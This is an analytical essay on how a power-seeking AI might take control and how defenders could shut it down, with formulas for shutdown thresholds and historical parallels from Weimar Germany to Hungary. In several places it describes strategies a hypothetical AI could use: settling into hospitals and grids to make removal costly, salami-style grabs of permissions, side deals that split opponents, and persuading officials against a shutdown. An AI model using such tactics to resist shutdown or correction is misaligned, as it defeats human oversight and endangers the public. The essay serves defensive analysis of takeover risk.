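### Institutions that no longer need people

Dependence could also change whose losses an institution takes into account. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence gradually, without any hostile AI or sudden technical leap. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A state that lives on income tax has reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and to worry when they strike. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, the state would have less reason to look after its workers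 or worry about strikes.

Competition would speed this up, because a company or state that kept people in slow, expensive roles would fall behind one that did not. Losing influence in one area could also cause people to lose it in another. For example, a company that no longer needed workers could spend some of its savings on lobbying against the laws that protect them.

In the formula, C would rise as institutions handed more work to AI, and the L they counted would fall. An agency that got its revenue, analysis and security from AI might hardly notice a takeover that was a disaster for the population. If C were 15 percent of output and the agency counted a loss of only 20 percent, p* would be 75 percent. This gradual process is not an AI power grab, since no AI needs to attempt one. But it would give institutions less reason to resist a later attempt, and it might happen without any particular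 event that raised the alarm.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume steady technological progress. A recession, a run of accidents or a political backlash could interrupt the process while people could still change course. Institutions also serve some people they do not need economically. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway has stayed democratic despite its large oil revenues, though its democracy was well established before it found oil.

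These examples weaken the claim that institutions stop serving people as soon as they no longer need people's labor. But in each example, people still count the votes, run the courts and command the police. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is much stronger for a society in which AI also does those jobs. The Pentagon in 2026 was far from that point, since its leaders could still order a popular AI removed and eventually have the order carried out.

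### Replacing one model with another

If several companies sell similar models, defenders can switch off the dangerous one and use another. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, and that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. A hospital might therefore have a substitute running the same day, but its staff might work badly with it for months.

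More importantly, the substitute may also be unsafe. Developers use similar training methods, so their models may share the same fault. In the AI Security Institute's tests in July, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI misbehaved.

Suppose that replacing a model costs 1 percent of output, and let s be the chance that, if the first model is trying to seize power, the substitute would too. The replacement then prevents a takeover only in the remaining cases, and the threshold becomes

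p* = C / ((1 − s) × L).

With L still at 50 percent, p* is 2 percent if the substitute is certainly safe, 4 percent if s is 50 percent, and 10 percent if s is 80 percent. If all the models share the fault, replacement achieves nothing, and defenders have to consider the full shutdown, which has a threshold of 30 percent. Having several suppliers therefore protects well against a fault in one company's model, but much less against a fault in the way everyone trains AI.

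### Switching off only part of the system

Defenders could also leave the essential uses running. The export controls that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came close to this. The order arrived on June 12, 2026, and barred only foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone, but its other models kept working. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026).

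The government needed little proof. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The episode fits the formula well because the shutdown disrupted little. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days, so hardly anyone could have depended on it, and most customers could go back to an older model. The episode is much weaker evidence about a system that people have built their work around for years.

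Suppose a full shutdown would cost 15 percent of output, 3 percent from the less important uses and 12 percent from the essential ones. If the less important uses account for half the danger, switching off only those is worthwhile once p reaches 12 percent, compared with 30 percent for a full shutdown. But an AI trying to keep its position would do best to establish itself in hospitals, power grids and military networks, where people would be slowest to remove it. If that left the less important uses with only a tenth of the danger, the partial shutdown would be worthwhile only once p reached 60 percent.

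A short shutdown may be the better compromise. If losing the AI for a year would cost 15 percent of annual output, losing it for a day would cost about 0.04 percent on average. A day's shutdown to investigate would be worthwhile at a less than 1 percent probability of a takeover, even if the investigation had only a one in ten chance of leading defenders to stop it.

Businesses already cope with interruptions of about that length. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a count of 18 major outages at four large cloud providers between January and November 10, one of which lasted 22 hours. But restarting can be difficult. In the November outage, some of Microsoft's servers stopped responding again after the company restored their traffic, and some of its early fixes did not work as expected. With an AI shutdown, somebody would also have to decide, perhaps after a single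 day, whether the AI is safe to turn back on.

### What governments accepted in 2020

Britain's economy shrank by about a tenth in 2020, after the government closed shops, schools and restaurants to slow the COVID-19 pandemic. Many other governments also accepted steep losses. With L at 50 percent, a cost of 10 percent gives a threshold of 20 percent. Democracies can clearly bear costs as large as those in these examples.

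However, by the time most European governments ordered lockdowns in March 2020, patients had already filled hospitals in northern Italy, so governments were responding to a clear danger rather than a 20 or 30 percent chance of one. The lockdowns also caused only part of the economic damage, because many people would have avoided crowded places anyway. The pandemic is good evidence that governments would switch off an AI that was visibly killing people, but weak evidence that they would switch off one they only strongly suspected was dangerous.

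On December 31, 2019, Taiwan acted on a suspicion and began checking passengers arriving from Wuhan. Its economy grew in 2020, though strong demand for its computer chips also helped. Few governments acted early, even though doing so was much cheaper than waiting for certainty.

During the Covid-19 lockdowns, millions of people kept working from home over the internet, and the British government paid most of the wages of millions who could not work. A broad AI shutdown could disable the tools that made this possible, including the systems a government would use to send out payments. The shutdown might also have to last until someone built an AI that people could trust, with no equivalent of a vaccine in sight.

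Governments and companies can lower the cost of a shutdown before an emergency by keeping paper procedures, training staff to work without AI and practicing shutdowns. This preparation costs money, and a company that keeps spare staff may lose business to one that doesn't. But Jackson argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage if AI accidents become common, because companies and countries that recover quickly will keep more of the benefits. If these preparations reduced the cost of a shutdown from 15 to 5 percent of output, the certainty needed to justify one would fall from 30 to 10 percent.

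## An AI that divides its opponents or wins some of them over

Unlike the coronavirus or a flood, an AI seeking power can watch its opponents and treat each of them differently. It could offer one government better terms in exchange for not resisting, or make quarrels among its opponents worse.

In the contest formula, the AI gains by using half its effort to divide the defenders if this cuts their effort by more than half. Suppose again that the AI has 1 unit and the defenders mobilize 5 of their 20, which gives the AI a 17 percent chance of winning at m = 1. If it used half a unit to divide them and they then mobilized only 1, its remaining half unit would give it a 33 percent chance.

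### Small steps

Salami tactics are a way of taking something large in slices too thin to fight over. Thomas Schelling explained them in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, with the example of a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling noted that most commitments are vague in their details, and that no country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border. An intruder can start with something that small, call it an accident if anyone resists, and go further if nobody does.

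An AI that helps run a ministry might ask for access to the ministry's payment records, then for authority to hold suspicious payments, and later for authority to release them. Granting each request could save money, and none of the requests would be an obvious reason to declare an emergency.

Richard Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, treats each slice as a fait accompli, a gain that someone takes quickly and in full, so that opponents must either accept it or pay to reverse it. In his model, the victim gives way when retaliating would cost more than the present and future losses it expects to prevent. In simplified form, the victim retaliates only if

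w(s + qF) > K.

Here s is the value of the slice, F is what the victim would lose to later slices, q is the probability that those slices will follow, w is the probability that retaliation works, and K is what the victim would lose by retaliating. Suppose s is 5, F is 40 and K is 15. If retaliation is sure to work, the victim fights back once it thinks more slices are at least 25 percent likely. If retaliation works only half the time, that threshold rises to 62.5 percent. If it works less than a third of the time, the victim never fights back, even when it knows that it will lose everything slice by slice.

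An AI could keep q low by having an innocent reason for each step. It could lower w by taking things that people would struggle to take back, such as work they no longer know how to do. James Fearon modeled two states that keep dividing territory, where each gain makes its owner stronger in the next round. He found that giving way can be rational for the victim at every step, and that the equilibrium looks like salami tactics.

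Most of the historical evidence concerns land. Dan Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat made a state hand territory over. From 1945 onward, the figures were 82 and 2, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). The same article reports that 28 of the 112 seizures were attempts by the victim to take the land straight back, which means that victims hit back at once in a third of the other 84 cases. Altman's newer study of 175 attempted conquests up to 2024 found that large conquests have become rarer while small seizures continue, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026).

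The figures of 112 and 13 count only successes, so they don't show whether a given seizure is more likely to work than a given threat. They also leave out large invasions such as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990. But they suggest that states that want a small piece of land usually take it without asking. An AI would have another reason to do the same, because a public threat would make the danger common knowledge.

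Defenders can often undo an AI's seizure of software more easily than a seizure of land, because an administrator can often revoke the AI's access in minutes, while retaking land usually requires an army. An AI's fait accompli would last only if people could not find everything it had taken, or could not do without it. The AI could also misjudge its opponents, as Argentina did in 1982 when it seized the Falkland Islands and expected Britain to accept the loss. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands within eleven weeks.

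Vague boundaries make such seizures easier. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an unclear stretch of border or an island between two countries, and that these grabs were less likely to provoke a war. AI law also has many gray areas, including everything an AI can do before it causes the harm that triggers most reporting rules.

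Schelling thought a state with vague commitments could protect itself by occasionally reacting when it did not have to. A developer could copy this by withdrawing an AI's permissions at unpredictable times, even when nothing seems wrong. Defenders can also use slow pressure themselves. In June 1945, French troops refused to leave part of northern Italy they had occupied against Allied plans. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and they did. An AI that still depends on people for electricity and replacement chips is vulnerable to the same pressure, provided all its suppliers join in.

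### A ruler who shares the gains

The term "salami tactics" comes from a method of splitting opponents. According to Maass, the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their party. The Smallholders' Party won 57 percent of the vote in November 1945. The next spring, it expelled some of its deputies under Communist pressure. More expulsions and arrests followed, and by August 1947 its share of the vote had fallen to 15 percent. Soviet troops occupied Hungary throughout, which made the Communists' demands much harder to refuse.

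Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modeled the general problem. A ruler stays in power unless two groups, A and B, both resist. The ruler can respect both groups' rights, or violate one group's rights and share the gain with the other. The following payoffs are illustrative but keep the structure of Weingast's game. If the ruler respects both groups' rights, each group has 8 and the ruler has 2. If the ruler violates A's rights, A loses 6, of which the ruler keeps 4 and gives 2 to B. Resisting costs a group 1, and if both resist, A gets its 6 back and B loses its 2.

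| What the groups do | Ruler | Group A, wronged | Group B, favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Only A resists | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| Only B resists | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

A would give up 1 to recover 6, but it cannot win alone. B gets 10 by giving way and only 7 by helping A, so it stays out. A knows this and gives way too. In an assurance problem, B would join once it was sure that A would fight, but here B would still stay out because it prefers the new arrangement.

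B might think differently if it expected to be the next victim. Suppose the game has a second round, and A will help B then only if B helps A now. Staying out gains B 3 in the first round, but if the ruler turns on B in the second, B will have 2 instead of 7. B should help A if it thinks it is more than 60 percent likely to be next. Without the ruler's bribe of 2, staying out would gain B only 1 and the threshold would be 20 percent, so the bribe triples the risk B will tolerate.

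If the game continues for long enough, the groups can protect themselves by resisting together when either is wronged. Weingast thought groups would find this hard to do spontaneously because they disagree about which acts are wrong, but that a constitution or a negotiated pact could help by listing those acts. His main example was England, where many Tories supported the Crown in the early 1680s while it attacked their Whig rivals. Then James II turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene. The Bill of Rights, passed the following year, listed things that future monarchs could not do.

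An AI could act like the ruler in Weingast's game by damaging one country's networks while supplying another with medicines or industrial designs. Rival states would be especially tempting partners because they already suspect each other of cheating. A human ruler usually has to take from somebody else what he offers as a bribe, but an AI might produce it by doing useful work, and the group that accepted might never see a victim. But the ruler in Weingast's game already holds office. An AI without much power would have to persuade its partners to help it get some, and they could ask for a lot in return.

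### The East India Company in Bengal

Something similar happened in Bengal, one of India's richest provinces, where the English East India Company had traded for more than a century. In June 1757, about 3,000 Company troops under Robert Clive faced perhaps 50,000 men under Bengal's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, at Plassey. The Company had secretly agreed to make Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, the new nawab, and Bengal's leading bankers, the Jagat Seths, supported the plot. Mir Jafar and other commanders kept a large part of the army out of the battle, and the Company won with fewer than a hundred casualties.

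The Company then turned on its partners. It had promised the merchant Omichund a share of the nawab's treasure to keep him quiet, but Clive had put the promise only in a fake copy of the treaty, and Omichund got nothing. When Mir Jafar could not pay what he owed, the Company replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim gave the Company three districts but later fell out with it over trade duties, so in 1763 it fought him and brought Mir Jafar back.

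By then other rulers had recognized the danger. Mir Qasim joined forces with the ruler of neighboring Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, but about 7,000 Company troops defeated them at Buxar in October 1764. The alliance had never been solid, and the emperor went over to the Company after the battle. In August 1765 he granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year.

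The grant gave the Company legal authority over revenue from more than 20 million people. Local officials could keep collecting taxes in the emperor's name, and anyone who refused to pay was now defying the emperor as well. By 1773 the Company had stopped sending him the money it owed him.

Diplomacy was only part of why the Company won. Its troops were well drilled, the Royal Navy had helped it recover Calcutta early in 1757, and Siraj ud-Daulah had enemies at court who might have overthrown him without foreign help. At Buxar, it also had to win a real battle against opponents who had at least formally united. But without Mir Jafar's help at Plassey, the Company might never have had the money and territory it used at Buxar. Its first partners probably saw it as a useful ally in a local quarrel, since it had not yet ruled a province. People might see an AI the same way if its only known ambition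 was to be helpful.

### Persuasion

An AI might also win people over just by talking to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved opinions 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for them. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

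The models seemed to win because they wrote so much. They produced replies of about 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An official who suspects an AI of manipulation could therefore remove much of its advantage by accepting only a short memo from it and reading it slowly.

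Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9. As only a rough analogy, persuasion might shift the share of defenders willing to act by the same amounts. If 75 percent would join a shutdown that needs 70 percent, a persuasive AI could cut that share to 62 percent just before the decision, and the shutdown would fail. If the same conversations had taken place the previous year, the share would be 73 percent, enough for the shutdown to succeed.

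Covert persuasion works much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these participants' opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 21 points. The researchers concluded that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through an argument.

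Recent elections support them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that one firm's 3 million AI-written messages to voters led to about 35,000 conversations. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms passed $187 million, mostly for Republicans, who lost heavily. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) adds that polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas successful AI persuasion should have helped the side that spent more on it.

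But voters who ignore a text message are a poor guide to how an AI would influence the people able to stop it. An engineer or a minister's adviser may talk to an AI all day and ask it directly whether an alarm is serious, so the AI would already have their attention. It would also need to persuade far fewer people. However, engineers and advisers would have colleagues to consult and more reason than a paid volunteer to check what the AI told them.

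Warning people in advance about AI persuasion has had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing users a chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested, while a plain label had little effect. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken its effect. Defenders would rarely have a hostile AI's real instructions to show people, so their warnings would probably resemble the less informative kind.

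### People who might not object

So far the defenders have agreed that an AI takeover would be bad. In November 2026 some of the people building AI argued publicly over the related question of whether humanity should hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios' *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would do so, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

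The report does not give the number of employees who held this view, and none of them is known to have defended a seizure of power. Someone can favor a gradual and lawful transfer of control to AI and still fight an AI that took control by deceit. But a lawful transfer would be harder to tell from a seizure if the AI advanced through small steps that people had approved, much as elected leaders have sometimes dismantled democracies by legal means. The groups in Weingast's model had to agree on what counts as a wrong before they could resist together, and people who already wanted AI to make more decisions might see those steps as a welcome change that came early rather than a wrong.

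Others may defend a system because they are fond of it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite new protests, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

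Nobody had accused GPT-4o of seeking power, and many of its admirers would presumably have given it up if it had sought power. Its withdrawal suggests that a devoted minority can delay a determined company but not stop it. Such a minority would matter more if it included the people who control access to the company's systems.

### Why the deals may fail

An AI that offers a side deal has to convince its partner that it will keep its word. Myerson (2008) examined the same problem among human leaders in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. Once a leader has beaten all rivals, he gains nothing by paying the supporters who helped him, so people hesitate to support him in the first place. In Myerson's model, leaders can recruit more help if they give their supporters a court that could bring down a leader who cheats them. An AI that accepted such a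 check would give up part of the control it wanted.

How much trust a partner needs depends on what it thinks would happen otherwise. Suppose its help would guarantee the AI's victory, after which it would gain 10 if the AI kept its promise and lose 90 if it did not. If the AI would win anyway with probability a, the partner should accept only when its trust in the AI, t, satisfies

t > 0.9(1 − a).

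If the AI would certainly lose without help, the partner has to be more than 90 percent sure the AI will keep its promise. That threshold falls to 45 percent if the AI has an even chance of winning without help, and to 9 percent if it has a 90 percent chance. An AI therefore has the most trouble finding partners at the start, when it needs them most, and its offers become more attractive once people think they have already lost. The AI could also lower the threshold by paying in advance. At an even chance, paying 20 up front lowers it from 45 to 25 percent.

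The AI also risks having its secret deals discovered. In a January 1917 telegram, Germany secretly offered Mexico an alliance and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the First World War. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram, American newspapers published it on March 1, and Congress declared war five weeks later. German submarine attacks on shipping were the larger cause, but the telegram angered many Americans who had not cared much about the submarines. Exposing an AI's deal could similarly unite people if they learned that the AI had made it. If they learned only that one of their governments had a secret agreement, they might trust one another less.

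Defenders can get help from other AI systems, as Hugging Face did in July. Such systems could also counter a hostile AI's arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with almost 4,000 Americans. The models could raise belief in the theories roughly as readily as lower it, but later corrections reversed the false beliefs. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

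These refusals came from a model under its developer's control, and a hostile AI could try to recruit other AI systems as it recruits people. The agents that joined the July attack so readily were mostly copies of one model. A defender would therefore be safer asking a model trained by a different company for help, though that model might share the same fault.

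## Past seizures of power that were and were not resisted

Human usurpers also have to recruit helpers, and once they claim power they need many more people to obey them. In the cases below, people could see the seizure of power happening and someone had the means to resist it, so these cases help show whether people act once they notice a threat.

### Two coups in Germany

On the morning of March 13, 1920, about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin to overthrow the elected government. They belonged to a volunteer brigade that the government had ordered to disband. Hours earlier, the defense minister had asked the army's commanders for protection, and nearly all refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The president and most ministers fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

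The Social Democratic leaders called a general strike that morning, and the largest union federation backed them in the afternoon. The strike grew quickly, according to Schneider (2021) in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*. The Communists, many of whom hated the government, joined after a day. The Christian unions and the civil servants' federation followed, though many of their members had already stopped work. About 12 million people took part. Trains stopped, nobody delivered the mail or connected telephone calls, and no newspapers came out.

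Kapp also needed people to carry out his orders, and many would not. Most officials outside the east refused to work for him, and the central bank would not pay his soldiers. He offered the unions a share in his government, but their leader, Carl Legien, turned him down. Kapp then threatened strike leaders with summary execution, and soldiers fired on strikers in several places. He gave up on March 17, the fifth day of the coup.

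On July 20, 1932, German unions did nothing when Chancellor Franz von Papen removed the government of Prussia, a state with about three-fifths of Germany's people. Papen used an emergency decree from President Paul von Hindenburg and put himself in charge of the state. Prussia's Social Democratic interior minister, Carl Severing, commanded 90,000 police and said he would yield only to force. That afternoon, he let a newly appointed police chief and two officers escort him from his office. The Prussian government sued, and the court ruled partly in its favor in October, too late to make any difference.

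In *Wir haben unsere letzte, unsere große Stunde verpaßt* (1982), an interview with Hans O. Hemmer, the miner Karl van Berk remembered waiting that night with other union members in Oberhausen, in the industrial Ruhr region. They were ready to stop the railways, trams, power stations and post as soon as the order came. Their local secretary telephoned the miners' union in Bochum, which was in touch with the union federation in Berlin. When no order had come by three in the morning, they went home. Van Berk believed a general strike would have put the Prussian government back in office.

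Van Berk was recalling events from fifty years earlier, and a hall full of committed union members was hardly typical of German workers. He also said he did not know whether people in East Prussia would have resisted. Union leaders told him soon after the events that a strike would have meant a bloodbath. They had another reason for caution, because more than six million people were out of work and employers could easily have replaced strikers. Managers at van Berk's mine gave notice to 49 men at a time, because dismissing more than 50 required official permission.

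In the assurance model described earlier, a response succeeds only if the share of people it needs is below 1 − c, where c is what each person loses by joining. Unemployment matters because it raises c. If c rose from 0.3 in 1920 to 0.6 in 1932, the cut-off fell from 70 to 40 percent. A strike that needed half of all workers would then have succeeded against Kapp and failed against Papen, even if workers disliked both men equally.

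Van Berk's account suggests that the missing signal mattered too. In 1920, the governing party and the unions both called for a strike on the first day, which made the plan common knowledge. In 1932, local members waited for a signal from Bochum, where the leaders were waiting for one from Berlin. The Social Democrats' executive had already decided on July 16 not to resist, because it feared a civil war.

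Papen was also a much stronger opponent than Kapp. He was already chancellor, so officials could obey him without obviously breaking the law. The Prussian government had lost its majority in that April's election and was only a caretaker. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1932*, a chronology that follows the historian Eberhard Kolb here, there was no revolt because the labor movement was divided and the army was determined to crush any rising. The army had stood aside in 1920, but this time one of its commanders, Gerd von Rundstedt, banned calls for a general strike, as a poster in the SZ Photo archive shows.

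Papen may have been less sure of himself than he seemed. Prussia's finance minister, Otto Klepper, wrote a year later that Papen had looked very uncertain when he met the Prussian ministers, and that the order to the army went out only after Severing had made clear he would not resist. Klepper was in exile by then and may have wanted to blame a colleague. But if he was right, the defenders gave up before finding out how committed their opponent was.

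Schneider argues that the republic's enemies learned from Kapp's failure and Hitler's failed putsch in 1923. They stopped planning open coups and tried to wear democracy down from inside, through elections as well as street violence. In 1928, Joseph Goebbels openly said the Nazis were entering parliament to arm themselves with democracy's own weapons. An AI whose first attempt failed in public might likewise try a quieter method next, or a later model might learn from written accounts of the failure.

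### Parliaments that gave up their powers

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On March 23, the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let his government make laws without parliament for four years, including laws that changed the constitution. On July 10, 1940, less than three weeks after France signed an armistice with Germany, the French parliament met in Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers.

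Both parliaments contained many politicians who had spent their careers defending democracy. In *Ruling Oneself Out*, Ermakoff (2008) calls votes like theirs collective abdications and argues that the usual explanations (coercion, miscalculation and ideology) are incomplete or misleading. In *Abdication and political collapse*, an article in Politika, he tests each one on the German vote, especially on the Center Party, a Catholic party that had supported the republic until then.

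Nazi activists had attacked opponents throughout the election campaign, and on the day of the vote on the Enabling Act, a crowd outside the building threatened trouble if the bill failed. The Social Democrats were in more danger than the Center Party, which voted for the bill, yet all 94 of their deputies who could attend voted against it. Some of them had considered abstaining in the hope of reaching an understanding with the Nazis, so they thought they still had something to lose.

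In February 1933, the Center Party's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, warned of a Nazi dictatorship in the party's bulletin. In early March, a confidential party memo described the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and reported rumors that the Center Party would be next. Yet after the war, the Center Party deputy Oskar Farny said that nobody in 1933 could have known where Hitler was heading. Ermakoff thinks that deputies who misjudged the Enabling Act mostly did so because they had already decided to vote for it and wanted good reasons.

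The third explanation is that the Center Party never cared much for parliamentary democracy and had some sympathy with Hitler's aims. But its deputies did not act as if they welcomed the bill. The former chancellor Heinrich Brüning called it the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament. Another deputy, Friedrich Dessauer, wrote that the decision was among the hardest of his life.

Ermakoff argues that most deputies were unsure what to do and looked to one another for an answer. Kaas told his colleagues that nobody could bear the responsibility of voting alone, so the vote had to be "depersonalized". Three deputies spoke against the bill at the party's meeting that afternoon, but no Center deputy voted against it in the chamber.

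*Non-action in times of catastrophe* (2019), a review of Ermakoff's book, compares the deputies' position to an assurance game, but theirs was slightly different. A defender in an assurance game wants to resist but fears doing so alone, whereas a deputy who mainly wants to match the group could end up on either side.

Ermakoff describes two ways in which a group can settle on a common position. In one, somebody commits publicly and each new supporter brings in others. In the other, members guess where the group is heading, either from private conversations or from how they expect everyone to react to a public event. His account of the first draws on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model. For example, in a hypothetical party of ten deputies, the first will oppose a bill whatever the others do, the second will if one colleague does, the third if two do, and so on, so all ten end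 up opposing it. If the second deputy needs two colleagues instead of one, only the first opposes the bill, although the party's views have hardly changed.

In such a group, one public statement can matter a great deal. On the night of August 4, 1789, French nobles in the National Assembly reacted angrily to speeches against feudal abuses. Then one of them, the duc de Châtelet, announced that he was giving up all his feudal rights. Others followed, and by 2:30 a.m. the assembly had abolished the privileges of the nobility and clergy. If a respected Center deputy had publicly announced a vote against Hitler's bill, others might have followed.

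The Center Party would also have needed another party's help to block the bill, which required two-thirds of the votes cast, or 359 of 538. If the Center's 73 or so deputies had all switched sides, about 371 votes would have remained in favor, enough to pass it. The bill would have failed if the 19 deputies of the Bavarian People's Party had switched as well. The Center needed this help because the Nazis had already removed some of the bill's opponents. Missing from the vote were 81 Communist and 26 Social Democratic deputies, most of them in jail, in hiding or abroad. If all of them had been present and voted no, the Center could have blocked the bill alone.

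Defeat in parliament might not have stopped Hitler, who already had emergency powers and thousands of armed supporters. Ermakoff's case against coercion as an explanation is also weaker than his case against miscalculation. Threats make it more dangerous to stand alone, so a deputy who might have followed one colleague may wait for five. Coercion can therefore cause the uncertainty he describes. In France, the army had just lost the war, and many members of parliament saw no leader to turn to other than Pétain. The 80 who voted no showed that refusal was possible, but they would have struggled to say what France should do next.

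### Hungary's slow seizure

Viktor Orbán consolidated power in Hungary over several years, without a coup or a single decisive vote like the one that passed Hitler's Enabling Act. In 2010, his party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support. Parliament passed a new constitution the next year. The government also lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out around a tenth of them. The European Union's top court ruled against the change in November 2012, but by then other judges had taken many of the posts. Under new election rules, Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014 with 45 percent of the vote.

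Other EU governments saw all this and had a legal procedure for dealing with it. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, four-fifths of the member states can declare that a country is at clear risk of seriously breaching the union's values. The country can lose its voting rights only after the leaders of all the other member states agree that it is committing a serious and persistent breach. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. Poland's government was facing the same procedure, and the two governments promised to protect each other.

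A unanimity rule is very hard to satisfy even without such a promise. If each of the 26 other governments had an independent 95 percent chance of voting yes, the vote would be unanimous only about 26 percent of the time. At those odds, the four-fifths rule would almost always produce a declaration of risk. But governments held repeated hearings and never voted on a declaration. Many may have seen little point in a warning they could not follow with a penalty.

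The EU had more success withholding money, because freezing a country's funds does not require unanimity. In December 2022, governments suspended €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. But Orbán could still veto other EU decisions, which gave him bargaining power. A year later, the European Commission released about €10 billion of other funds the day before a summit at which he could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met its conditions on judicial reform.

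On April 12, 2026, Hungarian voters removed Orbán after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz until 2024, led a new party called Tisza to a two-thirds majority, helped by the same election rules that had magnified Fidesz's victories. Orbán had tilted elections heavily in his favor, but he could still lose them, and he accepted the result.

### Voters who forgive their own side

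Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested why voters may let elected leaders undermine democracy. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates. The candidates differed in party and policies, and some supported undemocratic measures, such as restrictions on the press. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of their vote share. The loss was only 3.5 percent when the candidates had the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see in real elections. Only about 13.1 percent of people punished an undemocratic candidate when doing so meant voting against their own party.

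The vast majority could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones, so ignorance does not explain why people tolerated undemocratic behavior. Democrats and Republicans were about equally forgiving of their own side. Centrists who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic behavior four times as often as people who strongly preferred one candidate.

The model behind the experiment shows why polarization makes this worse. In the model, voters are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Each voter's satisfaction with a candidate falls with the square of the distance between them, and by a further 0.4 if the candidate is undemocratic. If the candidates stand at −0.5 and 0.5 and the one on the right is undemocratic, voters between 0 and 0.2, a fifth of that candidate's natural supporters, switch sides. If the candidates move out to −1 and 1, only those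 between 0 and 0.1 switch. Voters care about democracy as much as before, but they now lose more by switching to the other candidate.

People give up nothing when they choose between invented candidates, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 election for its seat in the House of Representatives, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Most of the state's registered voters were absentee voters, who had already cast their ballots, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted the next day. Voters punished the candidate by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

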